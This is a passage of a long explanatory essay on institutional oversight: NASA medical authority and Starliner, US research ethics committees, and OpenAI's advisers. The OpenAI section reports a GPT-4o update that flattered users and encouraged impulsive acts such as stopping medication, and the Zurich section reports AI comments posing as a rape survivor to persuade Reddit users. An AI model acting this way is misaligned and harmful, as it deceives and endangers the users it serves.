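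A health officer can also misjudge a change, or say it adds no risk to avoid conflict with colleagues. To limit the damage, the directive sends requests for exceptions on certain subjects to the chief even if the local officer sees no added risk. These subjects include life support, crew survival, launch and landing, docking, spacewalks, and the crew's ability to abort a flight. The directive is less clear about timing. Under its main text, the health officer is to report a decision "in a timely manner", but under its table of duties, the officer informs the Johnson physician before giving the programme an answer. The second version is safer because the physician can still object.

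### What goes on file

When a programme wants relief from a health requirement, the reviewers assemble a file. The directive lists what should be in it:

- the reason for the request, and an assessment of whether it changes the risk
- the supporting material, including cost and schedule
- the steps that will reduce the risk, with dates
- the organisations and experts who took part in the review
- every concern that anyone raised while the request was being worked out
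- the name and role of the manager who accepts the risk

This is close to the decision record that Rosenbacke and colleagues want from AI laboratories. Including cost and schedule is sensible because a later reader can see whether a medical judgement changed as a deadline approached. The manager's name matters because, under the directive's definitions, an exception needs the medical authority's approval and then a manager who accepts the added risk and takes responsibility for the outcome.

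Under the directive, reviewers "should" make sure that the file contains these items. The directive uses "shall" for what staff must do and defines "should" as good practice that is "recommended, but not required". An officer could therefore leave out the list of concerns without breaking the rule, and staff on a hurried programme would be most tempted to drop that item.

### Three choices for someone who disagrees

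When a decision comes up, the directive lets each team member agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. The second option is useful in an organisation that makes thousands of technical judgements, because people can disagree without starting a formal procedure. It also means that someone who stays silent after a meeting may still disagree.

Staff decide for themselves whether an issue is serious enough for a formal dissent, and no supervisor can rule it out as too minor. The dissenter asks NASA to record the disagreement and resolve it at a higher level. If the programme cannot settle a dispute over a medical decision, a physician such as the one at Johnson must hear the appeal, and then the chief, who is the agency's top doctor, must hear it. If the chief cannot resolve it, the Administrator, who heads the agency, "may" hear the appeal, which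 the directive defines as discretionary.

The directive also says NASA should respect differing views "without any suppression or retribution". It sets no penalty for managers who retaliate and names no separate office to protect dissenters, so the promise depends on other rules and on the managers themselves.

### The recommendation to fly

NASA certifies a flight through a series of reviews. The programme's health officer presents an independent assessment at a safety review and at the programme's own flight readiness review. The chief tells the responsible mission director what risk remains and whether to proceed. At the final agency review, the chief recommends "go" or "no-go" to the associate administrator.

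If the mission fails to meet a medical condition for flight, the medical officers can file an exception naming the exact statement they cannot endorse. Somebody must deal with every exception before launch. With this option, Cintron and Langdoc could have endorsed the launch in 2003 while refusing to vouch for a six-month stay without working monitors.

The exception does not let them ground the flight. The chair of the review can close the exception by approving the completed repairs or by accepting the risk. The Administrator can also approve a whole mission that breaks a health standard, after weighing factors such as national priorities and urgency. Medical officers therefore have something close to concurrence over routine exceptions to health requirements, but they can only advise on the launch itself, where the pressure to go ahead is greatest.

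NASA has a reasonable argument for not giving its doctors a veto. Doctors see the medical risk of a flight but not always the danger of leaving a station empty, and someone has to compare the two. The argument holds only if that person has heard the doctors' full case and signs the decision. The file and the exception are meant to ensure both, but they will not help if people have stopped raising objections.

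### Starliner

NASA's medical authority was long established when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried Barry "Butch" Wilmore and Sunita Williams to the space station in June 2024. Starliner's problems were mechanical, so they tested NASA's engineering and safety authorities, and how it handles disagreement, more than its doctors. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station, and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of the thrusters and docked.

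NASA then spent the summer deciding whether the astronauts could ride home in Starliner. After studying flight data and running ground tests, it sent the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March. Starliner's return supported the cautious choice. According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, a different thruster failed on the way down, and anyone aboard would have died if its only backup had failed too.

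The people who had worked on that choice described a bad process. Investigators interviewed 66 of them for a report that NASA released in February 2026. Crew safety was the main subject throughout, but some thought that strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme were lobbying. Some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended every one in case the decision was made there. One employee, quoted in Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management* (2026), told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

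These complaints agree with NASA's own conclusion that its wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. However, they are memories of a tense summer from people the report does not name, some of whom may have lost an argument. A formal dissent requires someone to raise it, and an employee who expects the concern to be dismissed probably won't. Neither NASA's statement nor The Space Review's account records how the technical authorities voted on the return, so it is hard to tell how much those authorities contributed to the right answer.

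The earlier decision to launch was worse. Thrusters had already failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first flight had suggested that they could overheat. NASA accepted the risk anyway. The investigators found that it had not resolved the heat problem and had in effect misdescribed how serious the danger was. If managers are given a wrong description of a risk, their formal acceptance of it is worth little.

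NASA also did not make clear who was in charge once things went wrong. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts, argued that NASA should have declared a mishap or a serious close call soon after the docking. Charlie Precourt, a panel member and former astronaut, said this would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. Wattles (2026) reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’* that NASA instead let the commercial crew programme investigate itself at first. NASA did not charter an independent team until February 2025, five months after the capsule landed.

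Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator in December 2025, called the self-investigation "inconsistent with NASA safety culture". He classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the agency's most serious category, which also includes Challenger and Columbia. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) notes that he did not mean to compare the flight to those disasters. The classification reflected a cost of about $200 million and what could have happened if the capsule had failed to dock.

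Isaacman promised that NASA's leaders would be held accountable for the failures, but he did not say at the time whether any managers would lose their jobs. He said no crew would fly on Starliner until engineers had understood and corrected its faults. NASA now plans another flight without astronauts, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that the redesign will keep crews off Starliner until 2028.

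## Ethics committees for research on people and animals

A scientist at an American university who wants to test a drug on volunteers or operate on monkeys usually needs a committee's approval first. An institutional review board reviews research on people, and an institutional animal care and use committee reviews research on animals. The rules for people followed scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. These committees can veto a study, whereas NASA's medical officers can only advise against a launch.

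### The power to refuse

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Review by Institution*, a university's officials may turn down a study that the review board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has not. The same rule appears in eCFR's *Review by institution*, which covers trials of medicines and medical devices, and eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* has a matching rule for animals. (The eCFR is the US government's online edition of its regulations.)

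A dean who wants a study to start can still argue with the committee. When an animal committee refuses a project, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher reply. It may then reverse its decision if it documents the reconsideration in its minutes.

The membership rules are looser. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2009) requires a review board to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The organisation's chief executive appoints the animal committee, which needs only three members, including a veterinarian with experience of laboratory animals and an outsider who represents the community. Members may not vote on a project in which they have a conflicting interest. This is weak independence by the standards of internal audit, because most of the people holding the veto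 can be employees of the organisation that wants the research done.

Animal committees sensibly let any member send a proposed project to the whole committee for discussion. Every member receives a list of the proposed projects. If nobody asks for a project to be discussed, a single qualified member may approve it or ask for changes, but cannot refuse it alone.

Both kinds of committee can also stop work already under way. A review board may suspend a study that breaks its conditions or unexpectedly causes serious harm. An animal committee may, by majority vote at a meeting, suspend a project that departs from the plan it approved. A senior official must then correct the problem and report it to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which enforces the animal rules.

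A review board's minutes must show who attended, how many voted each way, why the board refused a study or required changes, and how members settled disputed points. Animal committees must also keep minutes of their deliberations, and their six-monthly inspection reports must include any minority views.

The attending veterinarian has separate power. Researchers must consult the veterinarian, or someone the veterinarian names, when they plan a procedure that may cause more than slight pain. Under the wider animal research rules in the eCFR, the organisation must also give the veterinarian enough authority to ensure adequate care, so the veterinarian can treat a sick animal without waiting for the next committee meeting.

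### Facebook's experiment on emotions

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to find out whether emotions spread through posts. It hid some positive posts by friends from one group and some negative posts from another, and compared each with a group that had posts hidden at random. Among people who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts was about a tenth of a percentage point lower than in the comparison group. A review board would probably have asked about users who were already depressed, and such a small average effect is little evidence of how the experiment affected them.

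No review board examined the study that Adam Kramer of Facebook published in June 2014 with Jeffrey Hancock, a Cornell University professor, and Jamie Guillory, Hancock's former student. Cornell's review board had decided that it did not need to. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Cornell University* (2014), the university said that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, so he was not "directly engaged in human research".

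That explanation fits poorly with the paper, which credits all three authors with designing the research. A Cornell spokesman also acknowledged that Hancock and Guillory took part in initial discussions with Facebook, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Professor Involved in Facebook Study Affecting 700,000 Unknowing Users* (2014). Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, told VentureBeat that this work was part of the research. But she thought the board had reached the right result under the rules, because federal guidance that Cornell had adopted did not count such contributions as engaging the university in research.

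The authors gave the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), other reasons. The paper's editor said their letter had described Cornell's approval as covering a "pre-existing dataset", according to Retraction Watch, a site that follows problems in published research. She presumed that the data had existed before the authors went to the board. If so, the board became involved after Facebook had changed people's feeds, too late to protect them. The authors also told the journal that Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

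Unlike the joint board in the case of GPT-4 Turbo, Cornell's reviewers made the decision themselves, but they had to rely on the researchers' account of who had done what. If Cornell had published the exemption with that account, readers could have compared it with the paper's own credits.

PNAS did not retract the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), the editor-in-chief, wrote that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the main federal policy on research with people, but that it was still "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have followed the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The journal's own policy was that research it published should follow the Common Rule, so the editors were in effect expressing concern about a study they had accepted.

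Two law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, asked the journal to retract the paper and asked two federal agencies to investigate. Grimmelmann then learned that Cornell had promised to apply the Common Rule only to federally funded research (*Three Letters About the Facebook Study*, The Laboratorium, 2014). Regulators therefore might not have been able to act against Cornell even if its board had reasoned badly.

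### AI-written comments on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there over several months to measure how persuasive they were. They posted more than a thousand, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some comments, the AI posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some posts, a second model first guessed the writer's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the AI could tailor its reply. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content, but the people who read the comments did not know they were in an experiment.

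The forum's moderators made the study public in April 2025. The researchers' draft stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university described something weaker than approval. According to a university spokesperson cited by Ho (2025), the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The team did neither, and in a note quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments and argued that the topic was important enough to justify it.

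They could do this because the committee's opinion was not legally binding. Their draft presented the opinion as approval, but it was only advice, which they overrode. A committee with the veto that American committees have could have blocked the study until the team changed it. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. That method cannot show how the original posters would have responded, but a committee could reasonably have asked the team to start with it.

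The moderators also alleged that the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers switched to personalised arguments during the experiment without consulting it again. If they are right, the committee never judged the most intrusive part of the study. American animal research committees must approve any significant change to a project before it takes effect.

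The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, telling the moderators that the risks were minimal, the insights were important, and it had no power to block the paper. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing ‘Formal Legal Demands’ Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee said it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before researchers experiment on them. This should improve its advice, but researchers could still ignore it.

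### Neuralink's animal committee

Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, makes brain implants that let paralysed people control computers. Between 2017 and 2020 it tested them on monkeys at the University of California, Davis. The university wrote that its animal committee had reviewed the protocols thoroughly and required extra training and changes when an incident occurred. Taylor (2023) reported in *Regulator says found no animal welfare breaches at Musk firm* that in 2019 a Neuralink surgeon closed holes in a monkey's skull with a sealant the committee had not approved.

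Neuralink ended the partnership in 2020 and created its own committee. One current and one former employee told Reuters that the company had found the university slow and bureaucratic. Managers may not reverse a committee's refusal, but the rule does not stop a company from taking its next project to a different committee.

In late 2022, 19 of the 22 members of Neuralink's new animal-testing committee were employees, according to a company document described in Reuters' *At Musk's brain-chip startup, animal-testing panel is rife with potential conflicts* (2023). The chair ran the company's animal-care programme, and several members reported to her in their ordinary jobs. One source said this discouraged them from dissenting.

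Neuralink published its own account, *The Role of the Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee* (2023), four days after the Reuters report. The company claimed 10 voting members and seven alternates but named only nine voting members. Seven of the nine were employees and two were outsiders, as was one alternate. Reuters' figures also allow for three outsiders, so the two accounts differ mainly in how many employees they count, though the membership may have changed in the meantime.

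Neuralink argued that its employees understand its research better than outside contractors, who might approve anything to win repeat business. It added that university committees consist mostly of university staff. But a professor rarely loses much by voting against a colleague's experiment. Neuralink's full-time employees all receive shares, and at a company with one main product, almost everyone stands to gain if the experiments succeed. Neuralink barred committee members from voting on projects they worked on but let them vote on other projects that could raise the value of their shares.

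The USDA reported no conflicts of interest in 10 inspections since 2020. In July 2023 the agriculture secretary told Congress that inspectors had found no breaches beyond the 2019 incident, and that the committee formally met the requirement for a veterinarian and an outsider. But a federal official told Reuters that the company had not disclosed to inspectors how closely some committee members were connected to the chair. The USDA also rarely acts on such conflicts. Delcianna Winders, an animal law specialist, counted eight citations for them in more than 11,000 inspections over ten years, and none led to a penalty.

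The FDA, which regulates medical devices, did find problems when it inspected the company's California laboratory in June 2023. Its inspectors listed missing calibration records for pH meters, scales and a vital signs monitor (FDA, 2023, covering 2021 and 2022). Final study reports lacked a required statement from the quality assurance unit, and the unit had not noticed that water test records were missing. A similar inspection in Texas found no problems, according to *FDA finds problems at animal lab run by Musk’s brain implant company* (Taylor, 2024). The FDA later told Congress that it had found "objectionable conditions or practices" but left the company to fix them voluntarily, according to *US FDA cited animal lab at Musk’s Neuralink for ‘objectionable conditions’* (Reuters, 2024). The agency saw no violation that would undermine the device's safety.

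Employees described worse problems. Company records showed that staff had put implants of the wrong size into 25 of 60 pigs in 2021, and three people familiar with the committee told Reuters that it had let the company speed up its experiments. No inspection confirmed that the committee had approved work it should have refused. But inspectors who check for a veterinarian, an outsider and complete paperwork would be unlikely to discover such approvals, because a committee that defers to the company can have all three.

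### Why most tests on AI users need no committee

The Common Rule applies to research that the federal government conducts or funds, and to other research where an institution has promised to follow it. FDA rules cover trials of products the agency regulates. A private company that takes no federal money and is not applying to the FDA is therefore not covered by either set of rules, as Relias Media's *Social Media Study Faces Storm* explains.

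American federal rules define research as systematic work meant to contribute to general knowledge. *Institutional Review Board Approval*, by Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady, notes that only AI studies that meet the federal definition must go to a review board. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot to decide which to sell can call the comparison product development. OpenAI can therefore try an update to ChatGPT on some of its users without consulting an ethics committee, and American research rules did not protect the Bing users in India on whom Microsoft tested GPT-4.

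The rules would apply if a company tested a chatbot as a medical device for FDA approval, or if a university used a federal grant to run the same experiment. A company could still collaborate with academics and avoid review, as Facebook did, if the university concluded that its own staff were not engaged in the research.

Whether a study needs ethics review therefore depends on who funds it and why, and hardly at all on how much harm it could do. A student with a federal grant may have to ask the university whether a survey of 50 classmates about their moods is exempt, while a company can change how a chatbot talks to millions of lonely people without having to ask anyone.

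### Whether to extend review to companies

That mismatch is the main argument for bringing companies under similar rules. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls generative AI, which produces text and images, an extreme case of experimentation with "no formal mechanism for considering potential harms". Users cannot refuse a test they don't know about, and they cannot easily complain afterwards if it is never disclosed. The public learned of Facebook's experiment only because the researchers published the results.

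Meyer, who had partly defended Cornell, warned against treating experiments as the only danger. In an article she co-wrote, quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2015), she argued that testing a change on some people without their consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing it on everyone untested. She is right that a rule confined to experiments would give companies a reason to launch changes untested. That is a reason to base review on the risk of the change, whether a company tries it on 1 per cent of users or releases it to all of them. Her argument does little to defend the Zurich study, because nobody was planning to show everyone on the forum AI-written comments from an invented rape survivor.

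The Institute for Progress, a think tank, argues that a university's own board may see a particular type of complex trial only once a year. Independent boards that handle hundreds of similar trials become faster and more consistent, but universities rarely let their researchers use them, so the university boards face no pressure to improve. This argument is based more on incentives than on measured delays, though Neuralink's reported reason for leaving Davis suggests that companies notice the difference in speed.

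Moving the work to commercial boards reintroduces a financial conflict of interest. A specialist interviewed by Coons thought it naive to expect large commercial boards to ignore their business interests, and observed that the rules leave so much to each committee's discretion that a limited review can comply without putting participants first. In one small example of how much committees can differ, the university's committee ordered changes to Neuralink's experiments, while the company's in-house committee reportedly helped to speed them up.

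Some evidence also suggests that boards protect institutions. *Regulating Human Research*, by a sociologist who served on Boston College's board, describes managing compliance with federal rules as part of a board's job, alongside making ethical judgements. Cornell's board decided whether the university was engaged in the research, a question that determined Cornell's obligations but was unrelated to the risk to Facebook's users. It is hard to establish how much boards reduce harm overall. At a workshop on the question, the US health department (HHS) heard separate proposals to measure this through accreditation, peer review and checks on approved studies.

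A full committee meeting for every small change to a chatbot would be unworkable, so companies could copy the procedure that animal committees use to clear routine projects. The forum post *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?* proposes a looser version for experiments on AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, with reviewers who could work inside the company.

Facebook (2016) published its own process for reviewing research and offered it as a model for other companies. This kind of review can catch bad experiments, and the staff who run it will know the product better than a university committee would. However, a company that sets up a review process voluntarily can also change it, and the federal rule against reversing a committee's refusal does not apply to the company's managers.

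## OpenAI's mental health advisers and the plan for erotic chats

OpenAI chooses who reviews changes to ChatGPT, since no ethics committee has to approve them. In 2025 the reviewers included employees who try out each new version by hand and, from October, a council of outside experts on mental health and technology. OpenAI released an update in April 2025 despite some testers' doubts and had to withdraw it within days. In January 2026 the council reportedly objected to a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI intended to go ahead anyway, but it put the plan on hold in March.

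### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with people and praised them too readily. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also reinforced users' doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026).

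The problem arose in training, when OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score and other changes had weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked like an improvement when staff tested it alone.

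Before release, OpenAI put the update through automated tests, safety tests, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, and a trial with a small number of users. The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered deliberate misuse. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance.

Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the new version because the automated tests looked good and the people in the trial liked it. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

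The user trial was poor evidence on this point. People tend to like a model that flatters them, so the flattery could improve the result. The testers' unease did not have that weakness, but it was vague, and a company that cancelled every release that felt odd to someone would release very little. OpenAI could have held the update for a few days while the testers worked out what bothered them.

The problem was obvious by Sunday 27 April. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, a process that took about a day. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly because it ran the model on its own systems, but it could not take back the advice people had already received.

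OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch. If necessary, it would block a launch on testers' judgement alone, even when user trials looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, early versions for volunteers in some cases, and notes on the known limitations of even small updates. Someone would have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch. OpenAI did not name that person or let the testers withhold approval, so their opinion was still only advice, though managers had promised to take it more seriously.

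An October 2026 update gives some idea of how the promises have worked. OpenAI changed the model in the free version of ChatGPT to make its answers shorter and less flattering. According to the accompanying safety report, the new model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of the company's measures, and its score on OpenAI's mental health test fell from 51.7 to 48.7. OpenAI published these worse results, as it had said it would. But it gave the error rates only in a chart, and Infobae relays a complaint that the release note contained no comparison showing how much the flattery had fallen. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the improvement justified the worse results.

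### Outside advisers and employed staff

OpenAI said the April failure had made it recognise how many people now turned to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, published on 14 October 2025, it introduced a group to advise on such use. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists the eight original members, including Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, who studies technology and mental health, and David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies digital treatments for depression and anxiety.

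The council's role was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. "We remain responsible for the decisions we make," OpenAI wrote. It promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings but listed no decisions that had to go to the council, so OpenAI controlled when to consult the council as well as what to decide. It said it would share the results of the work but did not give members a right to publish their own advice.

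Advisers can still be useful on those terms if a company asks them early. Before the council formally existed, OpenAI consulted some of its future members about parental controls. They helped decide which controls to build first and how to word the message parents receive when their teenager seems to be in distress.

Critics noticed that the council had no suicide prevention expert. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* also reported that the first meeting focused on the benefits of AI. In the same article, council member De Choudhury said that for people who lack human company, a bond with a machine can be better than no connection. A later version of OpenAI's announcement lists only six members, leaving out Sara Johansen of Stanford and Andrew Przybylski of Oxford without explanation. Nothing links their absence to the dispute over erotic chats.

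OpenAI also has a much larger Global Physician Network, and some of its clinicians help shape ChatGPT's behaviour and test its replies. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on replies to people in distress, and its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers. OpenAI drew on 260 physicians for its health service, and Becker's Hospital Review's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* names several who work for American hospital groups. These doctors improve the answers, which is different from judging whether OpenAI should offer a product.

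Welfare specialists can also be employees. John Buckley, a child-safety specialist who previously worked at Google and Lego, joined OpenAI's Product Policy team in 2026 to lead its child-safety policy, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*. An employee like Buckley, or a clinician on the payroll, can sit in product meetings and hear about a plan while it is still an idea, but the company pays their salary and can dismiss them. A professor on the council has a job elsewhere and can object at less personal risk, but learns of a plan only when OpenAI chooses to present it.

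Working inside the company does not guarantee influence either. In March 2025, OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published worrying findings about heavy users of ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but they were unsure how hard to press the product team, according to a press investigation on the MIT Media Lab's website. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough. The company adopted the idea only months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The colleagues' doubts may have been reasonable, but a break reminder takes little work to add and is easy to remove, so it hardly needed strong proof.

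### The argument for adult choice

Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer "erotica for verified adults" in December. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary*, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that the post surprised his staff and that its timing frustrated some of them. The council had held its first session the week before, but it is unclear whether anyone had told its members about the plan.

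In August, however, Altman had told an interviewer he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar" to ChatGPT. He described such features as a way to increase growth or revenue at the expense of the company's long-term goal. In *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports these remarks alongside his October defence of the plan.

Altman defended the plan by comparing erotic chats to R-rated films, which adults may watch and cinemas try to keep from children. He said that OpenAI would still forbid content that harms others and would treat people in a mental health crisis differently, but that the freedom to use AI as one wishes was an important part of its mission. He had already acknowledged in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (Altman, 2025) that some of the company's principles conflict.

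Adults can buy erotic novels without justifying the purchase to a psychologist. Banning erotic chats for everyone restricts many people to protect a few, and it may also send users to smaller companies that attract less scrutiny. Psychologists can estimate how many people a product might harm, but their training does not determine how much risk adults should be free to take.

The comparison with films is weaker for a chatbot that replies, remembers and adapts to one person. In a post quoted by 404 Media, Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the rival developer Anthropic, said she was more worried about romantic relationships with AI than about erotica, because the relationships could make users vulnerable to the company that runs the chatbot. OpenAI's plans came close to combining the two. In the same week, Altman said a new version of ChatGPT would act more like a friend and seem very human for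 anyone who wanted that.

Altman's argument also depended on keeping children out. Mark Cuban, an American investor, doubted that OpenAI could do this well enough and predicted that parents would stop their children from using ChatGPT.

### The January meeting

OpenAI missed its December launch date. That month, an executive said the feature would arrive in the first quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*.

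In January, OpenAI briefed the council on the plan. Public knowledge of the meeting comes from a *Wall Street Journal* report, which The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises. The members unanimously objected that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access them. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had told the council that it intended to proceed despite the members' concerns.

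The Decoder writes that the members voted, while Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports only a unanimous warning. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because a vote would not have bound OpenAI.

If the report is accurate, OpenAI was overriding its advisers, as their terms allowed. The weakness was that the January briefing came three months after Altman had publicly promised the feature, so the members were asking him to break a promise. If they had been briefed before the announcement, they might have persuaded OpenAI, for example, to try erotic stories without a companion character or to finish the age checks first.

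Some employees shared the council's worries. According to The Decoder, they warned of compulsive use, of users moving on to more extreme material, and of chats replacing real relationships. OpenAI planned to allow only text at launch, with no erotic images, voice or video.

### How many children might get through

Figures on ChatGPT's users supported the council's prediction about minors. OpenAI estimates age from the way a person uses ChatGPT, and its system at one point classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would have treated about 12 million as adults, though not all of them would have sought erotic chats.

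OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. That is true, but it doesn't settle what error rate is acceptable for this use. A company can let fewer minors through by treating more users of uncertain age as children, but it will then turn away more adults or ask them for identification, and someone has to decide how to balance the two. The council could only point to the danger, whereas a reviewer with the power of concurrence could have insisted on a maximum error rate before launch.

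A separate *Financial Times* report put the error rate at about 10 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Next Web describes this as a share of all users, so it may be a different measurement and does not show that the system had improved.

### The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a policy executive who had reportedly opposed the plan, after a leave of absence in early January 2026. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*, the company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex. Beiermeister told the *Wall Street Journal* that the allegation was "absolutely false". TechSpot reported that OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to her views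 on adult content or any other issue she had raised.

The public evidence does not establish why she lost her job. Her opposition and her dismissal came close together, but the timing alone does not show that one led to the other. Finding out whether the discrimination claim was true would not establish the motive either, because managers can sincerely believe a false complaint or use a true one as a pretext.

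Directors could be required to approve the dismissal of any senior employee who reviews products, much as they oversee the dismissal of a chief auditor. They could then examine the complaint against the employee together with the employee's recent objections. This would protect the employee from retaliation and the company from being unfairly suspected of it.

### Why OpenAI stopped

In early March OpenAI postponed the feature again, this time without a new date. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as making ChatGPT smarter and more personal. The company still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right, according to the statement in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*. The Decoder adds that internal concerns and technical problems also contributed to the delay.

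On 25 March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI confirmed that the plan was on hold and said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Business Today (2026) reported that the company had already debated internally whether to scrap the feature altogether.

The advisers did not stop the plan in January. They may have influenced the later decision, since OpenAI promised research on the emotional dependence they had warned about. But employees had raised that danger too, and no published account traces the decision to the council.

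Technical failures probably contributed to the delays. The age checks were faulty, and engineers struggled to train models to produce erotica after years of training them to avoid it. When they used sexual material in training, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. A company can delay a product for such faults without accepting that the product is a bad idea.

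Commercial pressure had also grown. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", two people told the *Financial Times*. The company faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and had just listed them among the main risks to its business. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, noted that the US Federal Trade Commission was also examining how chatbots affect children. In the same week, OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, as part of a wider retreat from side projects.

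In The Next Web's judgement, the investors' objection may have been decisive, and the sequence of events gives this some support. OpenAI knew the council's view in January and continued with the plan. By late March, it was cutting side projects, investors had questioned the plan, and the *Wall Street Journal* had made the advisers' warning public. Outside pressure and the change in business strategy therefore look more important than the advice, although the advice may have mattered more once investors and customers could read it in a newspaper. A feature with better commercial prospects might well have been launched despite the same objections, because nothing in the council's terms would have prevented it.

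### The position now

In September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). In August OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that avoids romantic language and automatically enrols anyone the company detects as under 18, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that this reinforces delusions and dangerous behaviour, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*.

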